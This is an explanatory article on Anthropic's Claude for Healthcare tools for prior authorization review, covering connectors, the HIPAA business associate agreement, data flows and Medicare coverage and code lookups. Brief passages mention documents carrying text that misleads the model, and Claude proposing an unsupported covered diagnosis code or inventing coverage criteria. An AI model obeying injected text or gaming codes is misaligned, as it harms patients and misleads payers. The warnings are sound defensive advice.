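# Claude for Healthcare: agent skills and connectors for prior authorization, claims appeals, message triage and record summaries

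## What Anthropic released and the work it is meant to help with

Claude for Healthcare is a collection of connectors and sample instructions for Claude, the family of large language models that the US company Anthropic develops. Anthropic launched it on 11 January 2026 for health insurers, hospitals, medical practices and the companies that build software for them. It is mainly meant for administrative work, including checking whether an insurer covers a treatment, reviewing requests for advance approval, contesting refusals and sorting patients' messages. In Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*, a report from the launch, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, described "a coherent set of connectors" for the company's existing models and products. The launch did not include a new model.

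These tasks come from how the United States pays for care. A payer covers the bill. It can be a private insurer, Medicare (the federal program mainly for people aged 65 and over) or a Medicaid plan (public coverage for people with low incomes). A provider is the clinician, hospital or practice that delivers the care. Most of the paperwork passes between payers and providers while the patient waits for the result.

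### One scan, from order to appeal

Suppose a doctor orders an MRI of a patient's lower back. The patient has Medicare Advantage, a form of Medicare that private insurers run under Medicare's coverage rules. Before the scan, the practice's staff confirm that the insurance is active and find out what it covers. They also check whether the scan needs prior authorization, the payer's approval of a service before the provider gives it. If the practice skips a required approval, the payer can refuse to pay.

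NAIC's *Prior Authorization White Paper* (2025), a draft from the association of state insurance regulators, lists advanced imaging scans among the services most likely to need approval, along with expensive drugs, elective surgery, equipment such as wheelchairs, and more intensive kinds of mental health care.

The staff then put together a request. It identifies the doctor by a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number, and gives standard codes for the diagnosis (ICD-10) and the scan (CPT). It also includes the parts of the patient's record that show why the patient needs the scan. Much of the work is in that last part, because someone has to find the right notes and, if the practice's record system does not connect to the payer's, retype them into a web portal or fax them.

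The payer's staff confirm that the patient has coverage and that the scan needs approval. A clinical reviewer then compares the request with the payer's coverage criteria, which define medical necessity, the standard a service must meet for the payer to cover it. For a back scan, the criteria might require several weeks of physical therapy first. The payer can approve the request, approve part of it or deny it, and this formal decision is called a determination. If a document is missing, the reviewer can also pend the request, which means holding it open and asking for the document.

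If the payer approves the request, the patient has the scan and the practice sends a claim, which is a request for payment for a service already given. The payer can deny that too. Denying the request beforehand leaves the patient waiting for the scan or going without it, while denying the claim afterwards leads to a dispute over who pays for it. A missing authorization can also cause a claim to be denied. NAIC cites an analysis of 2023 data in which a missing authorization or referral accounted for 9% of insurers' denials of claims from providers in their networks, more than six million claims.

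The patient or the provider can appeal either kind of denial by asking the payer to reconsider, usually with more evidence. Appeals typically have two levels, the first inside the insurance company and the second before an outside reviewer. The provider's staff write the letter and collect the records, and the payer's staff read the case again. Some providers told NAIC that denial letters do not always give the clinical reasoning, which leaves the person writing the appeal to guess what the payer wanted.

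### Volume and staff time

The best counts of prior authorization requests cover Medicare Advantage, because its insurers have had to report them for years. KFF, a health policy research organization, reports 52.8 million determinations in 2024, or 1.7 per enrollee, in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers denied 7.7% of the requests in full or in part, about 4.1 million. Patients and providers appealed only 11.5% of those denials (about 470,000), and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed (about 380,000). KFF notes that a reversal may mean that the first decision was wrong, or only that the first request lacked a document.

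Newer figures cover more kinds of insurance. A federal rule made insurers publish their 2025 results by the end of March 2026, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from 14 large companies. For standard, non-urgent requests the averages were:

| Market | Requests denied | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|
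| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The 7.7% and 12% in the Medicare Advantage line were calculated differently, so they can't be read as a one-year jump. The newer average covers only the six largest insurers and weights them by enrollment, while the older figure counts every request. Weighting by enrollment gives more influence to a company like UnitedHealth Group, which has many members, receives few requests per member and denies an unusually large share of them.

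Insurers answered the median standard request in about a day in all three markets, so a faster review would save little time on a typical request. The long waits are in the slower half of requests, and insurers do not have to publish how long those take.

For providers, the burden of prior authorization is mostly labor. In the American Medical Association's *AMA survey*, 1,000 practicing physicians surveyed in 2025 reported an average of 40 requests per physician per week. These take up 13 hours of physician and staff time, or just under 20 minutes per request. Two in five physicians employ staff who work only on prior authorization. The numbers deserve some caution because they are physicians' own estimates and the association campaigns against prior authorization as insurers now practice it. AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026), a guide to the research for policymakers, sums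 up the literature on this burden: "Every available estimate is large; none is precise." It also notes that insurers and providers rarely agree about the burden because the insurer keeps the savings, while physicians' offices and patients bear most of the work and the delay.

This work takes so much labor partly because it is still only partly computerized. CAQH (2025), an organization that surveys health plans and providers about their dealings with each other, found that 98% of medical claims were fully electronic but only 40% of prior authorizations were. The share for attachments, the supporting documents sent with a request or claim, fell from 32% to 24% over the previous year, following a cyberattack on a major claims processor. CAQH (2026) estimates that a provider saves 15 minutes on each prior authorization by sending it in the standard electronic format instead of by fax, email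 or mail. Because this saving doesn't require a language model, a practice that moves from fax to electronic requests and adopts Claude in the same month cannot attribute all of the improvement to Claude.

### Skills and connectors

On its own, a language model can draw only on its training data and what the user gives it. That is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular payer covers a particular scan this month. Anthropic's release supplies agent skills and connectors to make up for this.

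An agent skill is a folder of written instructions and reference files. Claude sees a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions only when a task matches the description. The description in Anthropic's *Prior Authorization Review Skill*, for example, lists "Review this PA request" and "Assess medical necessity" as requests that should trigger the skill. Because the files are mostly plain text, an organization can rewrite them to fit its own policies without retraining the model.

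A connector lets Claude query an outside database or system. Anthropic builds its connectors on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*, describes as an open standard for connecting AI to external data sources. For the back scan, Claude could use a connector to fetch Medicare's current policy on the procedure instead of recalling an old version from training. Scripps AI Enablement's catalog entry for this connector, *CMS Coverage MCP*, lists it as read-only, so Claude can look up a policy through it but cannot file anything.

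Claude follows the procedure in the skill, using facts it gets through the connector. In November 2026, Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public test version of a feature that lets connector operators supply skills with their connectors. A company that runs a coverage database could then provide both the data and the instructions for using it.

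### What was in the January 2026 release

Anthropic's *Advancing Claude in healthcare and the life sciences*, the launch announcement, lists three new connectors for payers and providers, access to an older one, and two new skills:

- The CMS Coverage Database connector reaches the policies of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. These include National Coverage Determinations, which apply across the country, and Local Coverage Determinations, which apply in one contractor's region.
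- The ICD-10 connector looks up diagnosis codes and the procedure codes that hospitals use for inpatients.
- The NPI Registry connector helps staff verify a provider's identity.
- PubMed, an index of more than 35 million pieces of biomedical literature, already had a connector. What changed is that organizations under the US health privacy law, HIPAA, could now reach it through Claude for Enterprise.
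- The FHIR developer skill helps programmers write software that exchanges data in FHIR, the standard format for US health records.
- The sample prior authorization review skill takes a request, compares it with coverage policy and the patient's record, and drafts a recommended determination.

Only the last of these is a template for one of the administrative tasks that the launch advertised. The FHIR skill is for software developers. Anthropic's *How to use the Prior Auth Review sample skill with Claude* describes the prior authorization skill as a tool for "payer clinical reviewers" and a starting point for organizations to customize. Medical practices, which spend 13 hours a week per physician on prior authorization requests, got the connectors but no matching template for writing a request.

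The announcement discusses several other tasks in the same confident tone, which could mislead readers about what Anthropic released. It says Claude can support appeals by pulling together records, policies and earlier correspondence, and can sort portal messages, referrals and handoffs to find the ones that need attention first. Anthropic released no skill for either task, and both passages describe what a capable model could do with the right documents and instructions.

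Record summaries appear mainly as a feature for individuals. US subscribers to the Pro and Max plans could link their own health records and have Claude summarize their medical history or explain a test result. The closest equivalent for organizations is a brief mention that startups could use Anthropic's developer platform to build tools for reviewing patient charts.

| Task | What the launch provided |
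|---|---|
| Reviewing a prior authorization request (payer) | Sample skill and connectors |
| Preparing a prior authorization request (provider) | Connectors |
| Writing or processing an appeal | Connectors and a described use |
| Coordinating care and sorting patient messages | A described use |
| Summarizing a record | A feature for individuals; for startups, a platform to build on |

Press coverage did not always separate the two skills from Anthropic's examples of how customers might work. TechTarget's *Claude for Healthcare launches* listed prior authorization reviews, message triage and record summaries together as tasks the new platform supports. Help Net Security's *Claude connects to more healthcare data under security oversight* kept the skills and examples separate. The difference matters when planning a project, because a payer that wants to review requests can start by editing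 Anthropic's file, while a clinic that wants to sort messages has to write its own instructions, including the rules for what counts as urgent, and test them without a reference version.

Anthropic does not appear to have closed this gap by December 2026. At the start of that month, its product page, *Transform healthcare from insight to action*, still advertised appeals and message triage as uses of Claude, but offered only unnamed "sample skills" as a starting point. The public collection that holds the prior authorization skill has grown, though. Vibe Index (2026), a third-party directory, shows a skill named "contracts" that joined the collection on 1 July 2026, along with six others. The ones it describes cover FHIR development, clinical trial protocols and prior authorization review. The directory is weak evidence of what Anthropic has published, so a reader who needs an appeals or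 triage template may want to check the collection itself before writing one.

Some large customers are also putting Claude into this work through their own projects. In *Optum Partners with Anthropic to Deploy Claude Across Healthcare Claims and Revenue*, Pennic (2026) reported in July 2026 that Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, would deploy Claude in its claims and billing operations. That deal is with one company and doesn't include a template that other organizations can reuse.

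### Paperwork before care decisions

At the HLTH USA conference in Las Vegas on 16 November 2026, Anthropic's head of healthcare, Syed Mohiuddin, said that models can help with paperwork now and that healthcare organizations should use them to "take that administrative burden off the table" (Deans, 2026, *Anthropic’s health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions*). Mohiuddin said the gap between answering questions in conversation and acting independently on a patient's behalf "has several steps", including checking whether a system has enough reliable information and seeing how it behaves when a user is steering it toward a particular answer. Mohiuddin expected the first autonomous tasks to be low-risk, and presented these remarks as a personal view of where the field is going, not as Anthropic's product plans.

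Even for paperwork, the benefit of each AI tool needs to be checked separately. Deans cites a randomized trial of two AI programs that draft doctors' visit notes, with 238 outpatient physicians. One program cut the time physicians spent on notes by 9.5%, while the other made no statistically significant difference.

Prior authorization is also hard to classify as either paperwork or care, because the forms are administrative but the decision determines whether and when a patient gets treated. AcademyHealth describes a study by Kyle and Keating of Medicare patients who were already stable on oral cancer drugs when their plan began to require authorization. Compared with similar patients whose plans made no such change, their next refill came about 10 days later on average, and their odds of stopping the prescription within four months rose sevenfold. A mistaken denial can do that kind of harm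 whether a person or a model drafted it. According to Anthropic's announcement, Claude can "propose a determination" for the payer to review. This formally leaves the decision to the payer's staff, but in practice they make it only if the reviewer reads the record rather than just accepting the draft.

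## Setting up the tools and protecting patient data

Anthropic opened the connectors and skills to all paying subscribers, so an employee with a Pro account can install the prior authorization skill without involving anyone else. But the employee cannot lawfully put patients' records in that account. HIPAA requires a payer or provider to have a business associate agreement (BAA) with a vendor before the vendor handles identifiable patient data on its behalf. An organization using Claude's apps gets a BAA by turning on HIPAA coverage, which is unavailable on Free, Pro, Max, Ultra and Team accounts, according to Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans*. A nurse who uploads a patient's chart to a Pro account has therefore given it to a company that has no BAA with the hospital, even if nobody else ever sees the chart.

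Patients can link their own records to the same kind of account because HIPAA binds payers, providers and their vendors, not people handling their own data. Enterprise owners can get a BAA, but Team owners cannot. The two plans are easy to confuse because Team has administrators and a shared skills library, and Anthropic gives owners of both plans the same installation steps for the skill.

### Choosing a plan and signing the agreement

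HIPAA coverage is off by default on an Enterprise plan, and only the account's Primary Owner can turn it on. The Primary Owner opens "Data and privacy" in the organization settings, finds "HIPAA Compliance" and clicks "Enable". The next steps are to download and review the business associate agreement (BAA) and an implementation guide, then click "Accept and enable HIPAA". A checkmark in the settings confirms the change.

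That last click accepts the contract, whose wording the customer cannot negotiate. Some of the organization's settings return to their defaults, and nobody can reverse the change from the settings menu. Legal and IT staff should read both documents before the Primary Owner starts.

Organizations that build their own software on Anthropic's API sign a BAA and then ask Anthropic to activate coverage. An API agreement signed before 2 December 2025 does not extend to the Enterprise apps. Customers who buy Claude through another company's cloud should check whose agreement applies. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* excludes services bought through third-party clouds, but Anthropic's general table of BAA coverage lists Claude in Microsoft Foundry as covered.

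### What the agreement leaves out

Even with the BAA in place, staff can use some features that it does not cover, and Anthropic tells customers to keep patient data out of those. In November 2026 the features that matter most for this work stood as follows:

| Feature | Available to staff | Covered by the BAA |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, and projects within chat | Yes | Yes |
| Creating files in chat | Yes | Yes, without network access |
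| Web search | Yes | Yes |
| Skills | Once an owner turns them on | No |
| Connectors | Once an owner adds them | Not for data sent to third parties |
| Claude Code and Cowork on a staff computer | Yes | Only with extra configuration |

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers, and Cowork is its counterpart for office work. To bring both under the BAA, the Primary Owner has to apply a further HIPAA configuration. Anthropic offers this configuration only to customers with an account team, and the Primary Owner cannot remove it afterwards. Without it, the BAA covers Claude Code only for qualified accounts whose data Anthropic does not retain, and it does not cover Cowork.

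The BAA does not cover use of the prior authorization skill that Anthropic released for checking patient records, although the launch announcement promised that Claude could do this work "in a HIPAA-ready manner". Anthropic makes administrators who turn on skills responsible for their lawful use. For uncovered features in Claude Code and Cowork, its advice is to "Keep PHI out of it". PHI is protected health information, the legal term for identifiable patient data.

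On a cautious reading, staff should run the skill only on invented cases. However, an organization could copy the skill's instructions into a project in chat or into a program that uses Anthropic's Messages API, both of which the BAA covers. It should first get Anthropic to confirm in writing that this use is covered.

### Installing and editing the skill

Skills are off by default in an organization that has enabled HIPAA. An owner turns them on under "Plugins & skills" in the organization settings, in the "Policy" tab. The owner then downloads the skill as a ZIP file, edits it and uploads it to the organization's skills library. (Anthropic's tutorial for the skill uses different menu names and puts the library under "Admin settings", "Capabilities" and "Skills".) In Claude Code, two commands install the skill as Anthropic published it:

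```
/plugin marketplace add anthropics/healthcare
/plugin install prior-auth-review@healthcare
```

Staff can also use Claude Code to run a skill stored on their own computer, even if an owner hasn't turned skills on, unless the organization's managed settings block it. Leaving the main skills setting off is therefore not enough to keep uncovered skills away from patient data.

The most important file to edit is the rubric, which sets the rules for approving, pending or denying a request. The skill also needs some smaller edits to run properly. Its intake instructions, *Subskill 1*, have Claude call `cms_search_all` and `cms_lcd_details`, but the connector's current directory listing, Anthropic's *CMS Coverage*, lists `search_ncds` and `search_lcds` instead. Claude may work out which tool to use, but correcting the names means it doesn't have to guess.

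The release included no connector for CPT codes, so the instructions for checking procedure codes have Claude open a page on the CMS website for each code. Anthropic disables this kind of page retrieval on its HIPAA-ready API, and in Claude Code and Cowork under the HIPAA configuration. A payer using any of these has to replace the step with a web search of the CMS site or its own connector to a list of codes.

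Someone also has to read every file in the skill before staff receive it, because Anthropic's automatic security scan of skills does not run under the HIPAA configuration.

### Adding the connectors and running the sample case

The skill needs the CMS Coverage, ICD-10 and NPI connectors, and Claude stops with an error message if any of them is missing. According to Anthropic's *Using the CMS Coverage Connector in Claude*, organization owners add that connector by opening "Connectors" in the admin settings, browsing the list and clicking "Add to your team". Claude Code users install it with a command, restart the program and type `/mcp` to check that it connected. Asking a question such as "Does Medicare cover PET scans?" should then make Claude use it.

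For a first run, the user types "Use the prior-auth-review-skill" and chooses the sample files, five PDFs about a patient whose doctor has requested a biopsy of a 1.2 cm lung nodule. Anthropic estimates that the whole process takes four to six minutes.

The sample case tests the ICD-10 and CMS connectors but not the NPI connector. The sample doctor has a placeholder NPI, and when Claude finds that number together with the sample patient's member ID, it skips the registry and marks the doctor as verified. To test the NPI connector, staff need to look up a real doctor's NPI separately. The sample contains no real patient data, so a team can try it on a Pro account before paying for Enterprise. The team should then repeat the test in the setup staff will use, because features disabled there may break steps that worked on the Pro account.

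### What leaves the organization

All documents in a request go to Anthropic, whose models read them. How long Anthropic keeps the documents depends partly on the model. Some models, including Claude Fable 5, require 30-day data retention, so an organization that requires zero retention generally cannot use those models.

The connectors should receive much less. Anthropic's *Healthcare Marketplace for Claude Code* lists addresses at deepsense.ai, an AI company and Anthropic partner, for the three connectors that the skill needs. (PubMed, which the skill does not use, has an Anthropic address.) In its *CMS Coverage Connector* and *NPI Registry Connector* documentation, deepsense.ai names CMS's own databases as the source of the answers, while its *ICD-10 Codes Connector* uses a local copy of the code set. For the back scan described earlier, the skill's instructions would produce these queries:

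| Check | What Claude sends | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's registration | NPI | deepsense.ai, then CMS |
| Diagnosis | ICD-10 codes | deepsense.ai |
| Coverage policy | Description of the scan and the patient's state | deepsense.ai, then CMS |
| Procedure | CPT code | CMS website |

None of these includes the patient's name, member ID or birth date. But deepsense.ai receives the first three within moments, and for a rare condition, the doctor, diagnosis, procedure and state together could identify the patient. The service description is also free text. If the request form reads "MRI for Mrs. Alvarez, see attached", no filter in the instructions would stop Claude from copying the name into its search. An organization can reduce that risk by adding a rule that Claude search only for a standard service name.

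Anthropic and deepsense.ai may both keep records of the queries. Anthropic logs what Claude sends to a connector and what comes back, but does not train models on data from Team or Enterprise accounts. Each connector also has its own privacy policy. In *Building MCPs for Regulated Industries*, deepsense.ai recommends that healthcare servers log complete messages with timestamps and user details, but this general advice does not establish what its three public connectors store. Those connectors need no login, so staff can start sending queries before anyone has asked deepsense.ai about its logs. A privacy officer should ask first, because Anthropic's BAA does not cover this traffic.

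### What stays on the reviewer's computer

When a reviewer runs the skill in Claude Code, Claude also writes files to the reviewer's computer:

- `assessment.json` holds the patient's name, member ID, birth date and state, along with the clinical findings, earlier treatments and recommended decision.
- `audit_justification.md` repeats the patient's details and sets out the evidence for each coverage criterion.
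- `decision.json` records the final decision.
- `notification_letter.txt` is the letter to the provider.

These are ordinary text files that anyone with access to the folder can open. The request number is also sensitive because Claude makes it from the member ID plus the date and time, so an employee who quotes it in an email or a help-desk ticket discloses the member ID. The instructions also have Claude archive or back up old files instead of overwriting them, so patient records will build up on the computer unless the organization decides who deletes them and when.

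### PDFs or a link to the record system

The skill takes PDFs as input. Claude asks for the request form, clinical notes, imaging reports and laboratory results, and the user can add other documents. This requires no software project, and the reviewer knows exactly which documents Claude had. But somebody has to find and export the right pages. If the physical therapy notes for the back scan are missing from the upload, Claude cannot tell whether the patient skipped therapy or the clerk left out the notes.

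A FHIR link replaces the export with a direct query. Software requests the patient's therapy visits or imaging results from the record system and receives them as labeled fields with dates and codes. This saves staff time and can bring in records that a clerk might miss, but programmers have to build the link and the owner of the record system has to grant access. Much of the case for a scan may still be in the doctor's free-text notes, which Claude has to interpret with either method. PDFs are the sensible start for a small practice or a trial project, while a link makes more sense for an organization that handles many requests from the same record system.

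Anthropic's *fhir-developer-skill* helps developers build a connection to a record system but does not connect to one itself. It covers release 4 of the FHIR standard. According to its description in Playbooks, a directory of skills, it gives Claude the required fields for each type of record, the values those fields allow, and the coding systems to use, such as LOINC for laboratory tests and RxNorm for drugs. It also covers error handling, long search results, and SMART on FHIR, a method for limiting which kinds of data a program can read. Record systems return long results in pages, so a program that reads only the first page could miss the one note that meets a payer's criteria for prior authorization.

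BAA coverage also affects the design. A program can fetch the record through FHIR and pass the text to Claude through the Messages API, which the BAA covers. It cannot use Anthropic's file storage or batch processing services, because they are unavailable to HIPAA-ready API customers.

Gen Agent Trust Hub warns in a security audit, *prior-auth-review-skill* (2026), that submitted documents could contain text that misleads the model. Organizations should therefore treat these documents as untrusted input, whichever method they use.

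### Skills that come with a connector

Until November 2026, organizations installed skills and connectors separately. That month, Anthropic announced a test feature that lets connectors deliver skills, so users install nothing extra and the skills change whenever the operator updates the server. This could fix problems like the mismatched tool names, since the operator could update the instructions whenever it renamed a tool.

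Anthropic turned the feature on by default for Pro, Max and Ultra users and let Team administrators enable it, but listed Enterprise, the only one of these plans that can get a BAA, as "coming soon". None of the first companies Anthropic named as using the feature, including Shopify and HubSpot, works mainly in healthcare.

Automatic updates also have a drawback for prior authorization, because a connector operator could change how Claude evaluates a request without the payer uploading or approving anything. The payer would then be using instructions it hadn't tested. Even after the feature reaches Enterprise, a payer would do better to keep its review instructions in a copy that only its own staff can change.

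## Looking up coverage rules, codes and published evidence

When the connectors are running, Claude can search Medicare's coverage database, the ICD-10 code set, the NPI registry and PubMed. Each lookup provides limited information, and the main risk is that staff or Claude will assume a match proves more than it does. The coverage database can show that Medicare has a written rule on home oxygen, but not whether the patient's insurer uses that rule. Similarly, finding an active NPI in the registry doesn't prove that the doctor has a license.

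### National rules, local rules and coding articles

Medicare pays only for care that is reasonable and necessary for diagnosing or treating an illness or injury and that fits one of its benefit categories. For some services, someone has written down what "reasonable and necessary" means. CMS's *How to Use the Medicare Coverage Database* (2023) describes the documents that hold these rules:

- A National Coverage Determination (NCD) grants, limits or excludes coverage of a specific item or service.
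- A Local Coverage Determination (LCD) applies where no NCD exists or where an NCD needs more detail. Medicare Administrative Contractors, the companies that run Medicare regionally for CMS, write these.
- A local coverage article usually accompanies an LCD and gives coding and billing guidance.

A document's number shows its type. NCD numbers contain only digits and periods (240.2), while LCD numbers start with L, article numbers with A, and proposed LCD numbers with DL. A proposed LCD is open for public comment and not yet in force. In July 2026, for example, the contractor CGS announced a proposal, DL33797, to cover topical oxygen for some diabetic foot ulcers (CGS, 2026). The oxygen LCD in force is L33797, so a reviewer who overlooks the D could apply a rule that Medicare hasn't adopted.

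An NCD binds the contractors and the judges who hear Medicare appeals, according to CMS's *Medicare Coverage of Items and Services*, but it does not assign billing codes or set a price. Claude has to look for codes in the articles. CMS's *2025-06 Coverage API 1.5 Release Notes* (2025), which describe the data service behind the connector, place the lists of covered and non-covered ICD-10 codes under articles and include no such lists in the entries for LCDs. The sample prior authorization skill is written as if the LCD listed the covered diagnosis codes, so a payer that edits the skill should have Claude take them from the related article.

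### How the patient's state selects the rule

Contractors write LCDs for their own regions, so the written criteria for the same back scan can differ between states. Claude can call `get_contractors` to find a state's contractor and then search that contractor's LCDs. The sample skill searches by the patient's home state, which can lead to the wrong LCD when the patient travels for care. A competing product from Optum selects the policy by the date and location of the service. If a Kansas resident has a scan in Missouri, a reviewer should confirm which state's LCD applies before relying on the skill's result.

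The connector also makes it easier to find an LCD than to read one. Anthropic's current tool list includes `search_lcds`, which can identify the right document, but no tool for the skill's next step, retrieving the LCD's detailed criteria. For national rules, the list does include a retrieval tool, `get_ncd`. The gap is in the connector, because CMS's data service has supplied detailed LCD data since June 2025 to software that accepts a license agreement.

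If Claude has not retrieved the coverage criteria, it may fill in likely-sounding ones from its training data. To prevent that, a reviewer can open the local coverage determination (LCD) on the CMS website and give Claude the text. The skill also needs a rule that Claude must stop if it has not retrieved the criteria.

In 2023, CMS updated national documents in the database in real time, but it collected local changes on Sunday night and displayed them the following Thursday. A change that a contractor made on a Monday would therefore take ten days to appear. The connector's `whats_new_national` tool lists recent national changes. Anthropic's tutorial mentions a local version, but the current tool list doesn't include it. CMS advises providers to subscribe to their contractor's email list, which is still the safer way to follow LCDs.

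### When the search finds no policy

If the search finds nothing, the sample skill has Claude warn that Medicare may not typically cover the service. That warning is misleading, because Medicare may well pay for a service that has no NCD or LCD. CMS writes NCDs only in certain cases, contractors don't write an LCD for every service, and the general standard of "reasonable and necessary" still applies where neither exists.

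The search may also have missed a policy that exists. The connector holds only Part B policies, which cover outpatient care, equipment, laboratory tests and drugs that clinicians administer. A search for an inpatient stay or a pharmacy drug will find little, even if Medicare has rules for it. A search for a "breathing machine" may not match a policy on "oxygen equipment". The skill also requests at most ten results, so a broad search term could leave the right policy out.

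A reviewer should try a formal name for the service, check the state, and search the CMS website by code. According to CMS's *How To* guide to the database, entering a diagnosis code returns every document that contains it. If these searches find no policy, the skill lets the user continue with a general review of medical necessity or stop. The reviewer should then record the search terms and date in the file, so that a later reader can tell whether no policy exists or one search found nothing.

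### Which payers have to follow these rules

Federal regulation requires Medicare Advantage insurers to comply with national coverage determinations (NCDs) (Chan Robles, *42 C.F.R. § 422.101 Requirements relating to basic benefits*). They must also follow local coverage determinations (LCDs), according to Optum's webinar for health plans, *Simplifying Medicare compliance*. Where neither exists, a plan can adopt its own evidence-based criteria but must make them public. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) reported that CMS had proposed further provisions on these internal criteria but postponed them in its April 2025 rule.

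Commercial insurers and Medicaid plans have their own criteria, which many license from a publisher. Optum, for example, sells a set called InterQual, which the CMS connector does not include.

| Patient's coverage | Criteria to apply | What the connector holds |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Medicare, Part B | NCD, then LCD | NCD text; LCDs by search |
| Medicare Advantage | NCD, then LCD, then the plan's internal criteria | The Medicare rules for Part B services only |
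| Medicaid managed care | The plan's criteria | Nothing |
| Commercial insurance | The insurer's criteria, often licensed | Nothing |

The skill displays a notice that policies may differ "for a commercial or Medicare Advantage plan", which groups two different situations. The Medicare rule may be irrelevant to a commercial plan, but it is binding on a Medicare Advantage plan, where an internal policy on a point that Medicare has left open may be missing.

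For the last two rows of the table, someone has to check that the license permits copying the criteria into Claude, then supply them as a document or through the payer's own connector. Payers can also buy Medicare's NCDs and LCDs from Optum, which rewrites them as questions and answers and updates them monthly. Optum says one large health plan cut its time per review by 20% with them. This is a vendor's claim about an unnamed customer, but it suggests that some of the possible time savings come from organizing the rules well, with or without a language model.

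### A worked lookup: home oxygen at 89%

Suppose a practice in Ohio requests home oxygen for a 74-year-old woman who has chronic lung disease and is insured through Medicare Advantage. A fingertip sensor measured her blood oxygen saturation at 89% while she was at rest, breathing ordinary air. Claude searches for national policies on home oxygen, finds NCD 240.2 and retrieves the text.

The first thing to check in a coverage rule is its version. CMS's *Home Use of Oxygen* is in its second version, in effect since 27 September 2021. (One entry in its revision history gives the year as 2001, evidently a typo.) The first version was in effect for almost 28 years, so a model answering from memory could easily reproduce it. The revision removed a requirement that the patient be in a "chronic stable state" and extended coverage to acute conditions, according to Noridian's *Home Oxygen Initial Qualification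 Testing* (2026), a letter to physicians from the medical directors for all four Medicare equipment claims regions.

Claude then compares the measurement with the thresholds. The NCD accepts either oxygen saturation, as a percentage, or the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood, in millimeters of mercury (mm Hg). Group I patients have a saturation at or below 88%, or a pressure at or below 55 mm Hg. Group II patients, at 89% or 56–59 mm Hg, need at least one further finding:

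- swelling in the lower parts of the body that suggests congestive heart failure
- high blood pressure in the lungs, or the heart strain it causes (cor pulmonale), shown by one of several listed tests
- an excess of red blood cells, with a hematocrit (their share of blood volume) above 56%

At 89%, the patient is in Group II, and the measurement alone does not qualify her. If her notes mention swollen ankles, Claude can point to the passage, but a clinician has to judge whether the swelling suggests heart failure. Other readings would lead elsewhere:

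| Saturation on room air | Result |
|---|---|
| 88% at rest | Group I |
| 89% at rest | Group II, if the record has a further finding |
| 92% at rest, 87% during exercise | Group I for use during exercise, if oxygen improves the exercise reading |
| 92% awake, 87% asleep | Group I for use during sleep only, with no portable unit |
| 92% in every test | Groups III or IV |

The last two groups come from the LCD. Group III is for patients with normal readings who have a condition, such as cluster headaches, that improves with oxygen according to high-quality published research. Group IV is everyone else, and the contractors presume that oxygen is not reasonable and necessary for them. Claude would miss this distinction if it stopped at the NCD, although the NCD does allow contractors to cover patients it does not describe. The Ohio address makes little difference for this equipment because,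 according to the letter, the same LCD, L33797, applies in all four regions.

The treating practitioner must have ordered and evaluated the test, and the company supplying the oxygen equipment cannot perform it. If a hospital first prescribes oxygen as the patient goes home, the test must fall within the two days before discharge. An arterial blood test takes precedence over a sensor reading when they conflict, so a same-day blood result of 54 mm Hg would move this patient to Group I.

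Under the NCD, contractors must also allow for variations in measurement caused by the patient's age, skin pigmentation, altitude and other factors. A rule in the skill that denied every request above the 88% threshold would leave out part of the policy.

If the plan approves the oxygen under Group II, the letter requires a repeat qualifying test between the 61st and 90th day, and a new order, for Medicare to keep paying. Group I has no formal retesting requirement.

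Software can also misread the thresholds in this lookup. As plain text, the table in Noridian's letter gives the Group I limit as "<88", which would exclude a patient at exactly 88%, but the NCD includes that patient. The same table starts Group III at ">90", which leaves a patient at exactly 90% in no group, so text extraction probably changed "≤" and "≥" to "<" and ">". When a summary and an NCD disagree on a number, the reviewer should use the NCD. Checking one patient at each exact threshold is a quick way to find this kind of error.

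### Diagnosis codes: valid, billable and supported

The ICD-10 connector can check whether a code exists and, separately, whether a provider can bill with it. E11, for example, is a real code for type 2 diabetes, but providers can't bill with it because it is only a category heading. Anthropic's *Using the ICD-10 Connector in Claude* counts 117 codes in the E11 family, and a claim needs one with full detail, such as E11.9 or E11.65.

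The connector cannot check whether a code fits the patient's record, because it has no access to the record. Its documentation, *ICD-10 Codes Connector*, gives the example of type 2 diabetes with kidney complications. Searching for it brings up E11.21, for diabetic nephropathy, and E11.22, for diabetic chronic kidney disease. Both are valid and billable, so a validation message would look equally reassuring next to either one. If the notes say only "diabetes, kidneys worse", the coder should ask the doctor what the diagnosis is.

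The sample skill compares the submitted diagnosis codes with those the policy covers, and a code that isn't on the list can lead to a denial. Claude should not try to avoid the denial by proposing a covered code that the record does not support. A covered code also doesn't guarantee approval. The woman in Ohio, for example, may have a covered lung disease and still fail the oxygen test.

Searching by description matches text, so word choice matters for inpatient procedures, because ICD-10-PCS uses standard terms instead of everyday names. Anthropic suggests searching for "appendix" and "percutaneous endoscopic" to find a laparoscopic appendectomy.

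The code set changes every October. The 2026 edition added 487 diagnosis codes, deleted 28 and revised 38, and it applied to visits and discharges through 30 September 2026. Anthropic's guide and the connector's documentation describe that edition. Before using the connector for a December 2026 visit, staff should look up a few codes that took effect that October to check whether the operator has loaded the new set. Older claims need the edition that applied on the date of service, so a code missing from the current set may still have been correct.

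### Measuring whether the lookup improves coding

A language model that assigns codes from memory can invent a code, choose a category heading or pick a real code for the wrong condition. The connector can catch the first two errors but can't reliably catch the third, and it can't detect a diagnosis that the model missed in the chart.

Neither the guide nor the connector's documentation gives an accuracy rate for codes that Claude assigns with the tool. Anthropic's launch announcement cites two medical benchmarks for Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time, but one tests medical calculations and the other tests whether an agent completes tasks, so neither measures how accurately Claude assigns codes. Error rates from 2024 models working without a lookup tool are not a substitute, since both the models and the method have changed.

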